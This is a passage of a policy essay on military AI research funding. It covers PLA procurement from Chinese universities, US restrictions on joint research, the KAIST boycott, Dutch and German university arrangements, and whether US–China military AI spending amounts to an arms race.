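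The PLA often wanted delivery within three to six months. Budgets were mostly small, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They reasonably conclude that many projects were prototypes or trials and that the PLA expected some to fail. A doctoral project takes years, so a university group that accepts a six-month deadline will probably adapt something it has already built. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

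The PLA also asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Baptista (2026) reported in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that a university with deep PLA ties had obtained such chips in October 2026, although it was on a US export blacklist. China's military researchers therefore depend on Nvidia to some extent, as France does, but Washington is trying to cut off their supply.

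Other researchers will find the requests hard to check. The PLA's documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because they are sensitive.

### From a request to a working system

A request is evidence of what a buyer wants, and an award is evidence that the buyer chose a supplier to pursue it. The two CSET studies don't follow projects through to delivery, so they can't establish whether Shanghai Jiao Tong's control method worked or whether any unit uses it. Probasco and colleagues state that they have no information on the quality or performance of the systems.

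Evidence that a system works has to come from sources other than contract notices. Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016 by a former aircraft designer from the state arms industry, won six of the AI-related contracts. It also sold the PLA's rocket force a combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights show that the drone works, but not how much it can do without a human operator.

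The public records also leave out classified contracts, and successful suppliers may later win work that the PLA offers by invitation only. More than a quarter of the award notices have no price. The rest add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study also lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. For May to December, the number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study incorrectly gives this increase as 16%.

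These gaps probably skew the evidence toward newcomers and civilian universities. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry. If so, public notices will overstate these groups' share of the PLA's AI work, while the larger and more secret contracts stay with established companies.

### Is fusion working?

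The number of new suppliers is some evidence that China's effort to open defence work to civilian companies is working. Nearly three quarters of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, and two thirds of those began after 2010, during a period of reforms. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, the same share as research institutions and close to the 63% won by state-owned enterprises. Tengden's sale of a complete combat drone was one of the first by a company outside the state sector. McFaul told *The Wall Street Journal* that the "sheer ambition" in the data was surprising, in comments quoted by CSET.

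McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused this. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously in the same years, so the PLA might have found many new suppliers without the policy. The success rates are also overstated, because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders, which leaves out many losing bids. Major weapons contracts still go mainly to protected state companies.

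Having more suppliers doesn't guarantee better ones, either. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes a 266-person IT company that the PLA banned from its contracts for a year for submitting false bidding documents. Such violations are common in PLA procurement, according to the article. The ban is evidence that the PLA checks bids, but a buyer that receives many false ones will struggle to pick the best supplier.

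The contract notices are good evidence that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of organisations, including civilian universities, but weak evidence that military-civil fusion has made the PLA better at using it.

The Chinese government has always been open about its aim of closer civil-military ties. Early in Xi's rule, the Communist Party called for guiding strong private companies into military research and production. Under the government's 2017 AI plan, AI was to support command, military simulation and defence equipment. China's 2015 defence white paper described closer civil-military ties as an efficient use of national resources, with common standards, shared infrastructure and some training of military personnel at civilian universities. The British and French governments make similar arguments for their own programmes.

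China says less about particular universities. When the Pentagon blacklisted more of them in July 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and weaponizing scientific cooperation, according to *中国商务部：坚决反对美国防部制裁部分中国科研机构* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The ministry called the US accusations groundless smears, but the reported statement doesn't discuss the universities' military contracts.

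### The American limits on joint research

A 2019 defence act required the Pentagon to list foreign institutions whose activities might put American-funded research at risk. At first the list focused on the Seven Sons and PLA academies. The July 2026 update, which the Department of War published as its fiscal 2025 list, has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them Chinese. The additions include Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*, described this expansion as going beyond military-linked institutions. Kharon disputes that distinction because it found military ties at the civilian universities it examined.

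In section 215 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress renewed a limit on Pentagon funding for fundamental research with institutions on the list. The limit applies if an individual receives support from one of them, according to *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary from the Association of American Universities. Kharon describes the rules in force as broader, covering equipment from listed institutions and every employee of a university that receives the funding. The renewal was for one year, and the Pentagon can grant waivers case by case, according to the American Institute of Physics.

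Some members of Congress wanted a much broader restriction, the SAFE Research Act, which would have stopped every federal research agency from funding scientists who collaborated with "foreign adversaries". According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA conference bill is released* (2025), collaboration would have included taking part in conferences, and the act would have penalised scientists for contacts from the previous five years. University associations opposed the act, as did more than 750 scholars in a letter described in the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Congress dropped it from the final defence bill. But one academic group, the veterinary college association AAVMC (2025), asked Congress to include the narrower limit.

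Pressure from Congress had already ended some partnerships. In September 2024 the House committee on China reported that federal research money had gone to scientists and institutions with close ties to China's defence sector. It named Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

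In 2026 the Pentagon went further and ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). By 19 October its audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Five days earlier the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had written to the Pentagon asking it to expand its list of PLA-linked institutions (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*).

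Supporters of these limits argue that American taxpayers shouldn't help to build weapons that might be used against American forces. They can point to Shanghai Jiao Tong, whose materials laboratory worked on anti-ship missile parts while it was also working with American partners. An American professor may also have no way to learn of a Chinese colleague's military contracts, so a government list supplies information that universities lack.

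Critics answer that listing whole institutions punishes many scientists who do no military work. Only some of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' many institutes work for the PLA. The effects can also spread well beyond Pentagon grants. After the July update, the University of Illinois advised its researchers to use "extreme caution" even with informal collaborations. *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (董, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites experts who expect substantial harm to American research. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but McFaul and colleagues also warn that blanket restrictions could weaken American science.

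Much of the disagreement depends on what collaborators share beyond their published papers. Funding rules cannot stop a PLA engineer from reading the papers; they can only restrict things such as unpublished data, access to equipment and the practical knowledge people gain by working together. Collaborators may share a great deal of this in experimental fields like hypersonics. They probably share less in machine learning, where researchers often publish their code as well, although knowing why a training run failed can save another laboratory months.

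McFaul and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of each collaboration in detail. Bresnick told *The Wall Street Journal* that there was momentum towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy". He is probably right about the reason, since a university administrator can check a name against a list in a minute, but deciding whether a joint project on image recognition might help a drone find its target takes someone who understands both the research and the weapon.

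## Academics who refused military work or set conditions on it

The US government limits joint research with Chinese universities, and some academics have set their own limits on military work. In 2018 AI researchers threatened to boycott a South Korean university, and in September 2026 Dutch universities agreed terms with their defence ministry. Dozens of German universities have committed to civilian research.

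### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, opened an AI and defence research centre in early 2018 with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) cited Korean media reports that the centre would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for assurances. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* reported that he waited two weeks before proposing a boycott.

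More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would stop collaborating with any part of KAIST until Shin promised that its defence research centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They didn't ask him to close the centre or give up defence research. They were also uneasy about KAIST's partner Hanwha, which they said had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot, but they didn't require KAIST to end the partnership.

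AI researchers had signed open letters before, mostly asking governments or the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. This time they singled out one university and used their cooperation as a bargaining tool. A university with international ambitions has a lot to lose if other researchers refuse to work with it. The timing added pressure because a UN meeting on autonomous weapons was only days away, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns against them.

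Shin quickly replied that he was "saddened" and denied any intention to build such weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. The centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and an aviation training system, and KAIST would educate researchers and give advice. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories accepted his guarantees and called off the boycott within days, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reported.

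The boycott's effect is unclear. The signatories may have stopped a weapons project if the Korean press was right about the armed quadcopters. If Shin was right, they obtained a public promise not to do something KAIST had never planned. Discover assumed the first account in its headline, but the published exchange is consistent with both.

The promise also left KAIST wide discretion. Nobody defined "meaningful", the same gap that weakens the European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons. Unmanned navigation is useful for both survey vessels and armed submarines, and Shin's promise covered only KAIST's own research, not what Hanwha might later add to it. The signatories had no way to inspect the work. KAIST's relationship with the wider Hanwha group survived the dispute, and in 2021 the two announced a joint space research centre funded by Hanwha.

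### The Dutch letter of intent

Dutch universities negotiated before most of the new defence money arrived. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Cabinet wants knowledge and innovation for the armed forces*, the defence budget is due to rise by several billion euros in the coming years and to be €19 billion higher by 2035, with part of the increase for research. On 21 September 2026 Derk Boswijk, the junior defence minister, and Caspar van den Berg, who chairs the universities' association UNL, signed a letter of intent to work together more often.

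*Universiteiten willen nog meer samenwerken met Defensie* (Belleman, 2026) reported that university leaders had taken their time, holding a series of talks with ministry officials that Van den Berg described as learning to speak each other's language. The difficulty was that academics want to publish and work with colleagues from anywhere, while the ministry can demand secrecy. The resulting letter covers all forms of defence research, not only AI.

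The table gives the terms reported in *Defensie en universiteiten werken nog inniger samen*, an article by Belleman and Mare in Leiden University's newspaper. The last column lists problems that the terms don't settle.

| Issue | What the universities secured | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Existing Dutch and European rules on open science and intellectual property apply | Who gives way when the ministry wants a result kept secret |
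| Choice of projects | Universities and researchers decide which collaborations to enter | How far the supply of defence money will steer their choice |
| Individual refusal | Researchers choose for themselves whether to take part | What a doctoral student can do when a supervisor accepts the money |
| Payment | The ministry accepts the universities' usual way of calculating costs | How much it will spend |

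The ministry secured a public commitment from the whole sector and a shared starting point, so Van den Berg expects talks about new projects to get to the point faster. The rules that protect open science also include "knowledge security", the Dutch term for research security, so the ministry can cite them to limit who works on a project.

Critics could easily attack a clause that barred either side from making the letter public without the other's consent, unless the law required it. Both sides published the letter straight after signing. Van den Berg thought the clause was probably the ministry's standard wording and meant little. He is likely right, but the clause was awkward in a document meant to reassure people about openness.

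Cooperation was well under way by then. TU Delft had signed its own letter of intent in April 2025, and the armed forces have a base on its campus. The national research funder, NWO, had awarded its first ten grants for research on materials for defence, nine of them to technical universities. The letter allows researchers to apply through NWO or negotiate a contract directly with the ministry. Applying through NWO probably gives them more protection, because it is a civilian funder.

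The strongest objections concern who made the decision. Members of Leiden's university council told Mare that nobody had informed them of the letter. The same council had refused in 2025 to make defence one of the university's main research themes, partly because it feared giving the impression that defence money could make up for budget cuts. In November 2026 the national student union and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel published *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?* (Könning and Akkerman, 2026), a critical survey of military ties. Its examples include a Tilburg project on mini-drones for military decision-making. In the foreword, 17 academics argue that such partnerships bypass the normal supervision of university and faculty councils, and that ethics committees are nearly as invisible as the deals. They write that some of their colleagues don't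 dare to voice their worries in public.

Campaigners chose these examples to make a case, but a member of parliament took up the complaint about oversight. On 29 October Sandra Beckerman proposed a motion asking the government to ensure that an ethics committee reviews all research done with or for the ministry and that staff can register objections with it (Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*). She argued that such review is already compulsory in other ethically sensitive fields. Unlike the letter, her proposal would give researchers who are free to stay out of a project a way to object to their colleagues' research.

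The ministry's planned National Institute for Defence Technology will invite individual students and academics to pitch ideas and will visit campuses to look for useful knowledge, according to van Gameren (2026), in *Student of wetenschapper kan straks baanbrekend idee pitchen bij Defensie*. This respects individual choice, but it also makes it easier for the ministry to bypass a university council that has refused.

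### Germany's civil clauses

German universities that want to keep out of military research usually adopt a university-wide civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a rule in the university's constitution or a senate resolution that limits research to peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986. Its senate rejected any participation in research with a military use or aim, and called on members to turn down topics and funding that could serve armament. About 70 universities now have some version of the clause.

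University clauses on military research vary in wording and strictness. Some state only that the university wants to contribute to peace, while stricter ones require research to have a civilian purpose. Researchers generally assess their own projects first, and at universities such as TU Darmstadt they can bring doubtful cases to an ethics committee. The clauses rarely carry penalties, so they mainly give hesitant researchers a reason to decline military work and critics a commitment to cite.

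Rules against military research are hard to apply to AI. A ban on research with a military purpose would exclude a contract to develop tank recognition but allow a paper on image recognition that a missile maker could use. Extending the ban to any research with a possible military use would exclude much of computer vision and robotics. Most universities therefore look at who is funding a project and what it is for.

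Article 5 of Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, and the legal dispute is over who holds that freedom. Opponents of civil clauses say each scientist has the right to choose a subject, including a military one, so a binding clause violates it. Supporters answer that universities govern themselves and may set a common purpose, as long as they leave individuals enough freedom. On that view, an appeal to members' conscience is clearly lawful, but an outright ban on accepting a ministry's grant is harder to defend.

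German states have taken opposing positions on civil clauses. Bremen has required its universities to adopt them since 2015, while North Rhine-Westphalia dropped a weaker requirement in 2019. Bavaria has prohibited them since August 2024 under a law to support the armed forces. Under that law, universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so when the state government finds that national security requires it. The law also allows the armed forces of Germany and its NATO allies to use research results.

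No Bavarian university had a civil clause when the state banned them, so the ban only prevented future ones. The duty to cooperate with the military is the more serious change. In early 2025 a group of about 200 people and organisations, including the education union GEW, asked Bavaria's constitutional court to strike the law down, arguing that it violates academic freedom. Opponents of civil clauses make the same argument. Both objections have some merit, because Bremen's rule puts pressure on scientists who want to work for the army, and Bavaria's law could push universities into military work against their will.

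Bavarian universities have also voluntarily moved closer to the defence sector. In 2026 the Technical University of Munich formed a security and defence alliance with partners including the armed forces' university in the same city, and the arms electronics company Hensoldt signed a letter of intent to join. According to the trade publication GovConExec, the partners plan early demonstrators, secure computing platforms and sites for field tests.

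### What AI researchers think of defence work

The best-known survey of AI researchers' views on military work dates from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they contacted. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

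Around the same time, CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies and found that most felt positive or neutral about projects funded by the Pentagon. The two results are compatible, since the first survey was about specific uses and CSET's was about a particular customer, the Pentagon. But CSET's sample was small and included almost no academics.

Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before language models made AI a national priority, and opinion could have moved either way since. The general public's views on weapons were fairly close to the researchers' views. An Ipsos poll of 2020–21 found that about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons, with majority support only in India.

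The 2019 pattern fits the KAIST case well. Fewer people would probably have signed a letter against all defence research than one against a single kind of weapon.

### Does military demand damage academic AI research?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the worry in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Besides making a separate argument about war, they predict that their own field will change once armies depend on autonomous weapons. Governments would then regard machine learning and robotics as critical defence technologies and treat research on them accordingly.

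They warn that public money for academic AI would concentrate on dual-use topics, and that governments would restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with. They also warn that governments would draw some universities directly into weapons development, as China has.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that the restrictions would fail, because the methods are already public, engineers who can use them are not scarce, and even the hardware is ordinary. Their example is the V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in swarms and whose computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The American threshold for export controls was 4,800 trillion. They recommend guarding military datasets and finished weapons models, and leaving basic research open. Their reasoning holds for small drones but is weaker for the large language models that armed forces now use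 for planning and intelligence, which need scarce chips.

They cite Qian Xuesen as a historical warning. The United States expelled him, a rocket scientist, during the early Cold War, and he went on to found China's rocket programme. His case illustrates how restrictions can backfire, a risk that officials tend to leave out, though one case can't establish that restrictions usually do.

The Dutch case offers some support for the prediction about funding. Belleman attributes universities' interest in defence partly to the previous government's cuts to higher education, and Leiden's council also saw that the cuts made defence money tempting. The student union argues that outside money affects which subjects researchers study and which they neglect. But nobody has yet shown that Dutch computer scientists have changed their subjects, and ten grants for materials research are too few to shift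 a field. The Rathenau Instituut (2026), which studies science policy for the Dutch parliament, still lists the effect of defence research on researchers' questions and methods as something to find out.

The evidence of restriction is firmer, although military funding isn't always the cause. TU Eindhoven screens foreign students and researchers who apply to work in sensitive fields, and strictly controls entry to certain laboratories. Its president at the time, Robert-Jan Smits, said these measures followed earlier incidents (Cursor's *TU/e talks with Defense Ministry*). He mentioned them to show that the university was ready for defence work, for which it had not yet received a budget. Fear of foreign spying can therefore lead a university to restrict access to laboratories before any defence money arrives, and the money then gives it a reason to keep the restrictions. At KAIST, the threat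 of restriction came from academics, who were prepared to stop working with the whole university, including people with no link to the centre.

Bavaria comes closest to the third prediction, because its law lets the state require universities to cooperate. The law doesn't mean that any AI researcher there has had to build a weapon. The Dutch terms count against the prediction, because they included individual choice from the start.

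Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that defence funding for work with diffuse benefits, or no benefit for combat, is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom. They advise universities to treat military money as many already treat industry money, with ethics training, administrative oversight and clear rules about which projects are acceptable, rather than refuse it. Beckerman's motion calls for much the same. A review board costs little and would catch the most obvious weapons projects, but it would struggle with dual-use projects such as AMIAD's theses on fake images and influence campaigns.

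### The reply from the universities that say yes

Van den Berg answers that universities can only do independent research "in a free world where there is peace" (English version of Cursor's *Universities and Ministry of Defense sign letter of intent*, 2026). On this view, helping to defend that world protects academic freedom. He also says the work includes research on trauma among soldiers and on decisions in a crisis.

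Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and former Dutch science minister, went further in 2025, writing that Europe must get used to combining research and war again. Könning and Akkerman quote the passage with alarm in their foreword. Dijkgraaf said that half of federal research money in the United States has always had a military purpose, and he credited that link with producing Silicon Valley and the internet. The history is broadly right, but the figure makes his argument look stronger than it is, because very little of the Pentagon's research budget goes to early-stage research.

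Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that developing autonomous weapons as a deterrent might become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and built such weapons, and nothing else could counter them. They regard this as far from certain. A Dutch or Polish researcher watching the war in Ukraine may well think it more likely than they did in 2024. A blanket refusal by universities in democracies would also not slow the PLA's contractors.

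When Leiden University's council objected to two courses run with the defence ministry, Luc Sels, who heads the university's board, said that someone else would otherwise offer them, perhaps with less democratic supervision than a civilian university has. This is a fair point about courses and could apply to AI research too. But it depends on the university actually supervising the work, and the council later learned of the letter of intent only after it was signed.

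The need for help is a good reason to let willing researchers give it, but a much weaker reason to require it of a university or to keep the terms from staff. The 2019 answers on logistics suggest that many machine learning researchers would work on navigation without radio signals or on detecting drones. A ministry that needs only some of them can let the others decline.

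## Do these programmes amount to an arms race?

If an arms race requires rivals' military spending to grow unusually fast and in response to each other, these programmes do not so far amount to one. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would bring extraordinary growth in US spending, but there is no sign of an equal jump in China. The evidence that the two countries buy weapons with each other in mind is also stronger than the evidence that either country's AI programme caused the other's.

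The table compares the five programmes.

| | Who pays | Main instruments | Role of universities | Stated purpose | Known budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Defence ministry | A state AI agency, doctorates, joint laboratories, agreements with companies | Supervise theses and share laboratories | Sovereign control, and a place among the top three military AI powers | Nearly €2 billion for AI and data, 2024–30 |
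| EU | Common EU budget | Grants to groups from at least three countries | Join the groups, mainly for research | A competitive defence industry and strategic autonomy | €7.95 billion for all defence technology, 2021–27 |
| Britain | Defence ministry and civilian departments | A charter, student places, contracts with start-ups | Expand defence research and help with recruitment | Skills, economic growth and strategic autonomy | £182 million for defence skills, £3.1 million for one AI contract |
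| United States | Pentagon | Research grants, DARPA projects, large contracts | Did about half of the Pentagon's basic research in 2016 | "Military AI Dominance" | $54.6 billion requested for drones and autonomy, 2027 |
| China | PLA and state arms companies | Public tenders and contracts | Deliver specific methods and components | Civilian technology for a modern military | $535.5 million in published prices of AI-related contracts, 2023–24 |

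All five programmes rely on civilian researchers and are meant to secure technology that a foreign government can't cut off. But American officials talk mainly about beating China, while the French, British and EU programmes focus more on reducing dependence on suppliers, many of them in the United States, an ally. It is hard to call a French order for a Mistral model a move in an arms race, since France isn't arming against the United States, whose products it wants to avoid.

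The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the countries, because none of them is a total for military AI. The American figure is a request that Congress has mostly not granted, and the Chinese figure covers only contracts that the PLA published with a price.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race in the 1930s. In his equations, a state's military spending rises in proportion to its rival's. It falls in proportion to the state's own spending, because weapons use up money that people want for other things. A constant, which Richardson called grievance, pushes spending up (or down, if relations are friendly) whatever the rival does. For two identical states, A and B:

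yearly change in A's spending = (reaction × B's spending) − (cost × A's spending) + grievance

B's equation is the same with the letters swapped. Suppose grievance is 1 and cost is 0.5. With a reaction of 0.4, spending settles at 10 on each side, where the rival's arms push it up by 4, grievance pushes it up by 1, and cost pulls it down by 5. With a reaction of 0.6, spending grows without limit, because each extra unit on both sides adds 0.6 of pressure and only 0.5 of restraint.

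The next table follows each side's spending from zero and adds a pair of states that ignore each other completely.

| Years | No reaction | Reaction of 0.4 | Reaction of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

After a year, the competition that will stabilise and the one that will keep escalating differ by only about a tenth. Telling them apart takes several years of good data, which don't yet exist for military AI. AMIAD dates only from 2024, and the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is newer.

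The "no reaction" column also shows that two states' spending can rise together for years because both have the same worry, even if neither is responding to the other. Parallel growth is therefore poor evidence of a race.

When states react to each other's spending, they magnify the effect of whatever else drives it. If grievance doubles, spending settles at 4 instead of 2 for states that ignore each other, but at 20 instead of 10 for states with a reaction of 0.4. A war elsewhere could therefore start an increase in spending that rivalry then makes larger.

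Rivals are rarely identical, and in the general model, which allows them to differ, spending grows without limit only if the product of their reactions exceeds the product of their costs. With a cost of 0.5 on both sides, if one state reacts at 0.6 and its rival at 0.3, their spending still settles at about 15.7 and 11.4 respectively. A strong reaction from the Pentagon would therefore not be enough to cause a runaway race if Beijing responded mildly.

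Richardson also assumed that each side knows what the other spends. This is often untrue of military AI, where much of the spending is secret or included in larger programmes. A government that habitually assumes the worst about its rival's spending will behave like one that knows the true figure but reacts to it more strongly.

### Has spending grown fast enough?

Wallace's threshold is growth above 10% a year after inflation, but according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he applied the term "arms race" only to states with "roughly comparable" capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Of the five states, only the United States and China meet these conditions. France and Britain are allies, and Russia, the adversary they worry about most, isn't in the table.

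The American defence budget grew by more than 13% in fiscal 2026, to $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). After inflation, the increase was around 10%. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion, about 45% more. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $350 billion of this was reconciliation money, which Congress now looks unlikely to approve in full. The Senate committee's bill comes to about $1.07 trillion, roughly 7% above the 2026 total before inflation, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same items.

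Measured growth depends heavily on the base year, because a one-off law supplied much of the increase in 2026. The Pentagon's request would raise its general funding by 22.6%, DefenseScoop reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee, arguing for more money, pointed out that even its record bill amounts to 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of the years 2023, 2024 and 2025, when inflation was very low. Outside analysts think the true total is higher, but that would put China over Wallace's threshold only if unannounced spending were also growing considerably faster than announced spending. Wallace's definition requires both states to exceed the threshold, and on the available figures only one has reached it, for about one year.

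Karaca (2026), in *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, reaches the same verdict by another route. Karaca draws four conditions from the realist literature on arms races:

- The two states disagree about the balance of power.
- They have a functional military relationship, so that each one's forces matter to the other.
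- New technology is available that could lead to new weapons.
- Both states' defence spending rises suddenly and keeps rising.

The United States and China meet the first three, but Karaca finds no sudden and continuous increase in military spending on both sides. The university dates the thesis to February 2026, two months before the Pentagon published its detailed budget request for 2027, so the finding does not take that request into account.

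Many pairs of modern rivals would meet the first three conditions, so the deciding condition is spending. Nobody can call an increase in spending continuous until it has lasted several years, and a government that waited for that evidence would learn of an arms race when it was already well under way.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Dynamics* (2024), a study by the Turkish think tank SETA, uses the term "AI arms competition" rather than "arms race", which it reserves for a rivalry in which war is likely. It finds neither government willing to start a direct war with the other in the short term. But if a high risk of war is part of the definition of an arms race, it is circular to explain that risk by pointing to the race.

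Other scholars do call this an arms race, on the grounds that both countries are rapidly building AI into almost all of their forces. That is a looser test, and most modernising armed forces would meet some version of it.

### Is AI still 1% of the American budget?

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and once led the Pentagon team that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, also argues that AI's share of the defence budget is too small for an arms race. In October 2025 he told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that AI made up about 1% of American defence spending, which he said was "not an arms race" and "not even a priority".

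Scharre sees a competition to adopt AI. He thinks both countries will have access to roughly the same technology, so a lead of six to 12 months for American laboratories means little if the American military is five or ten years behind in using AI. He thinks how well each military experiments and reorganises matters more, and that it isn't clear who has the advantage.

In the interview, Scharre credited his 1% figure to work by Bloomberg from "a couple years ago". It is probably the estimate in his 2021 article, which put AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020. The table compares it with later figures. Its shares are based on totals of $1 trillion for 2026, $1.45 trillion for the 2027 request and $1.07 trillion for the Senate bill.

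| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development, as estimated by Bloomberg | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | Autonomous systems, as requested | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 | DAWG, as requested | $54.6 billion | 3.8% |
| 2027 | DAWG's collaborative autonomy alone, as requested | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| 2027 | "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", as requested | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
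| 2027 | DAWG in the Senate committee's bill | About $4 billion | 0.4% |

Most of the money in the larger figures is for things other than AI. In the 2026 request, about $12 billion of the $13.4 billion was for aircraft, boats, underwater craft and ground vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Some of those vehicles are remotely controlled.

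The same figures also leave out AI such as software that forecasts repairs, finds bottlenecks in supply chains or handles paperwork, which are examples Toh and Ayoub give. They estimate that AI-related programmes for autonomy, surveillance and intelligence analysis will likely cost more than $75 billion over several years. One of their examples is a contract worth up to $22 billion for soldiers' headsets, but the first supplier never produced an effective prototype.

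Scharre's 1% is still a fair guess for AI software, but it no longer describes what the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomy. He told Rodriguez that, judging by its budget, the military's real top priority was the F-35 fighter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill supports his view, with $14 billion for the F-35 and about $4 billion for DAWG. But the Pentagon had requested nearly four times as much for DAWG as the bill provides for the F-35.

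AI's small share of the military budget is also limited evidence against an arms race, because Wallace defines one by growth. Spending on AI could double every year and still be a small part of the budget for some time. But doubling an item that is 1% of the budget raises total military spending by only 1%, so AI can't yet cause the growth Wallace had in mind.

Showing that there is an arms race in AI spending requires comparing countries' military AI spending separately from their other defence spending, and the figures for China are missing. The PLA published more AI-related award notices in 2024 than in 2023, but the total value of the awards could still have fallen.

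### Can there be an arms race in a general-purpose technology?

Many writers also reject the term because AI isn't a weapon. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies use but which had much wider effects. Such technologies can change the balance of power without any arms race. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after industrialising, Europe had 62% and China 6%, and European military power had grown accordingly. With AI too, Scharre expects the larger long-term benefits to come from civilian uses.

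General-purpose technologies also tend to spread. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) suggested that AI could reach armed forces around the world much as steel and chemicals did in the late nineteenth century, which would make a lead hard to keep. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, objects that talk of an arms race treats a source of broad economic growth as a contest with one winner. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the leading companies are driven by profit and aren't building weapons. It also warns that progress can be measured in so many ways that people can support any story about who is ahead by choosing the right measures.

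States can race to build weapons that use AI even though AI itself is not a weapon, just as Britain and Germany raced to build battleships out of steel. Scharre himself accepts, in later work that Hatz cites, that a technology race can contain an arms race. The question is then whether states are racing to build particular weapons, such as one-way attack drones or robot units like France's Pendragon. These would be easier to count than AI, though governments publish few figures.

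CEPA's point about companies is also out of date. Bego notes that by 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed agreements with the Pentagon. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct drone swarms. According to Toh and Ayoub, one successful entrant plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones. OpenAI isn't making the drones themselves.

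Scharre has suggested that "arms race" might fit in a looser sense, the one biologists use for predators and prey that keep adapting to each other with neither gaining a lasting lead. Two armies would be in this kind of race if each kept automating more decisions to react faster than the other, and it could cost too little to show up in their budgets.

### What would show that one programme caused another?

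Growth rates can't show whether states are responding to each other. Good evidence would be a decision that came soon after a rival's move, was specific to it, and was described in internal papers as a response. A case in which one side cut back and the other followed would be even better evidence. The internal papers are mostly secret, so outsiders have to rely on timing, how closely one side's purchases match the other's forces, and officials' public statements.

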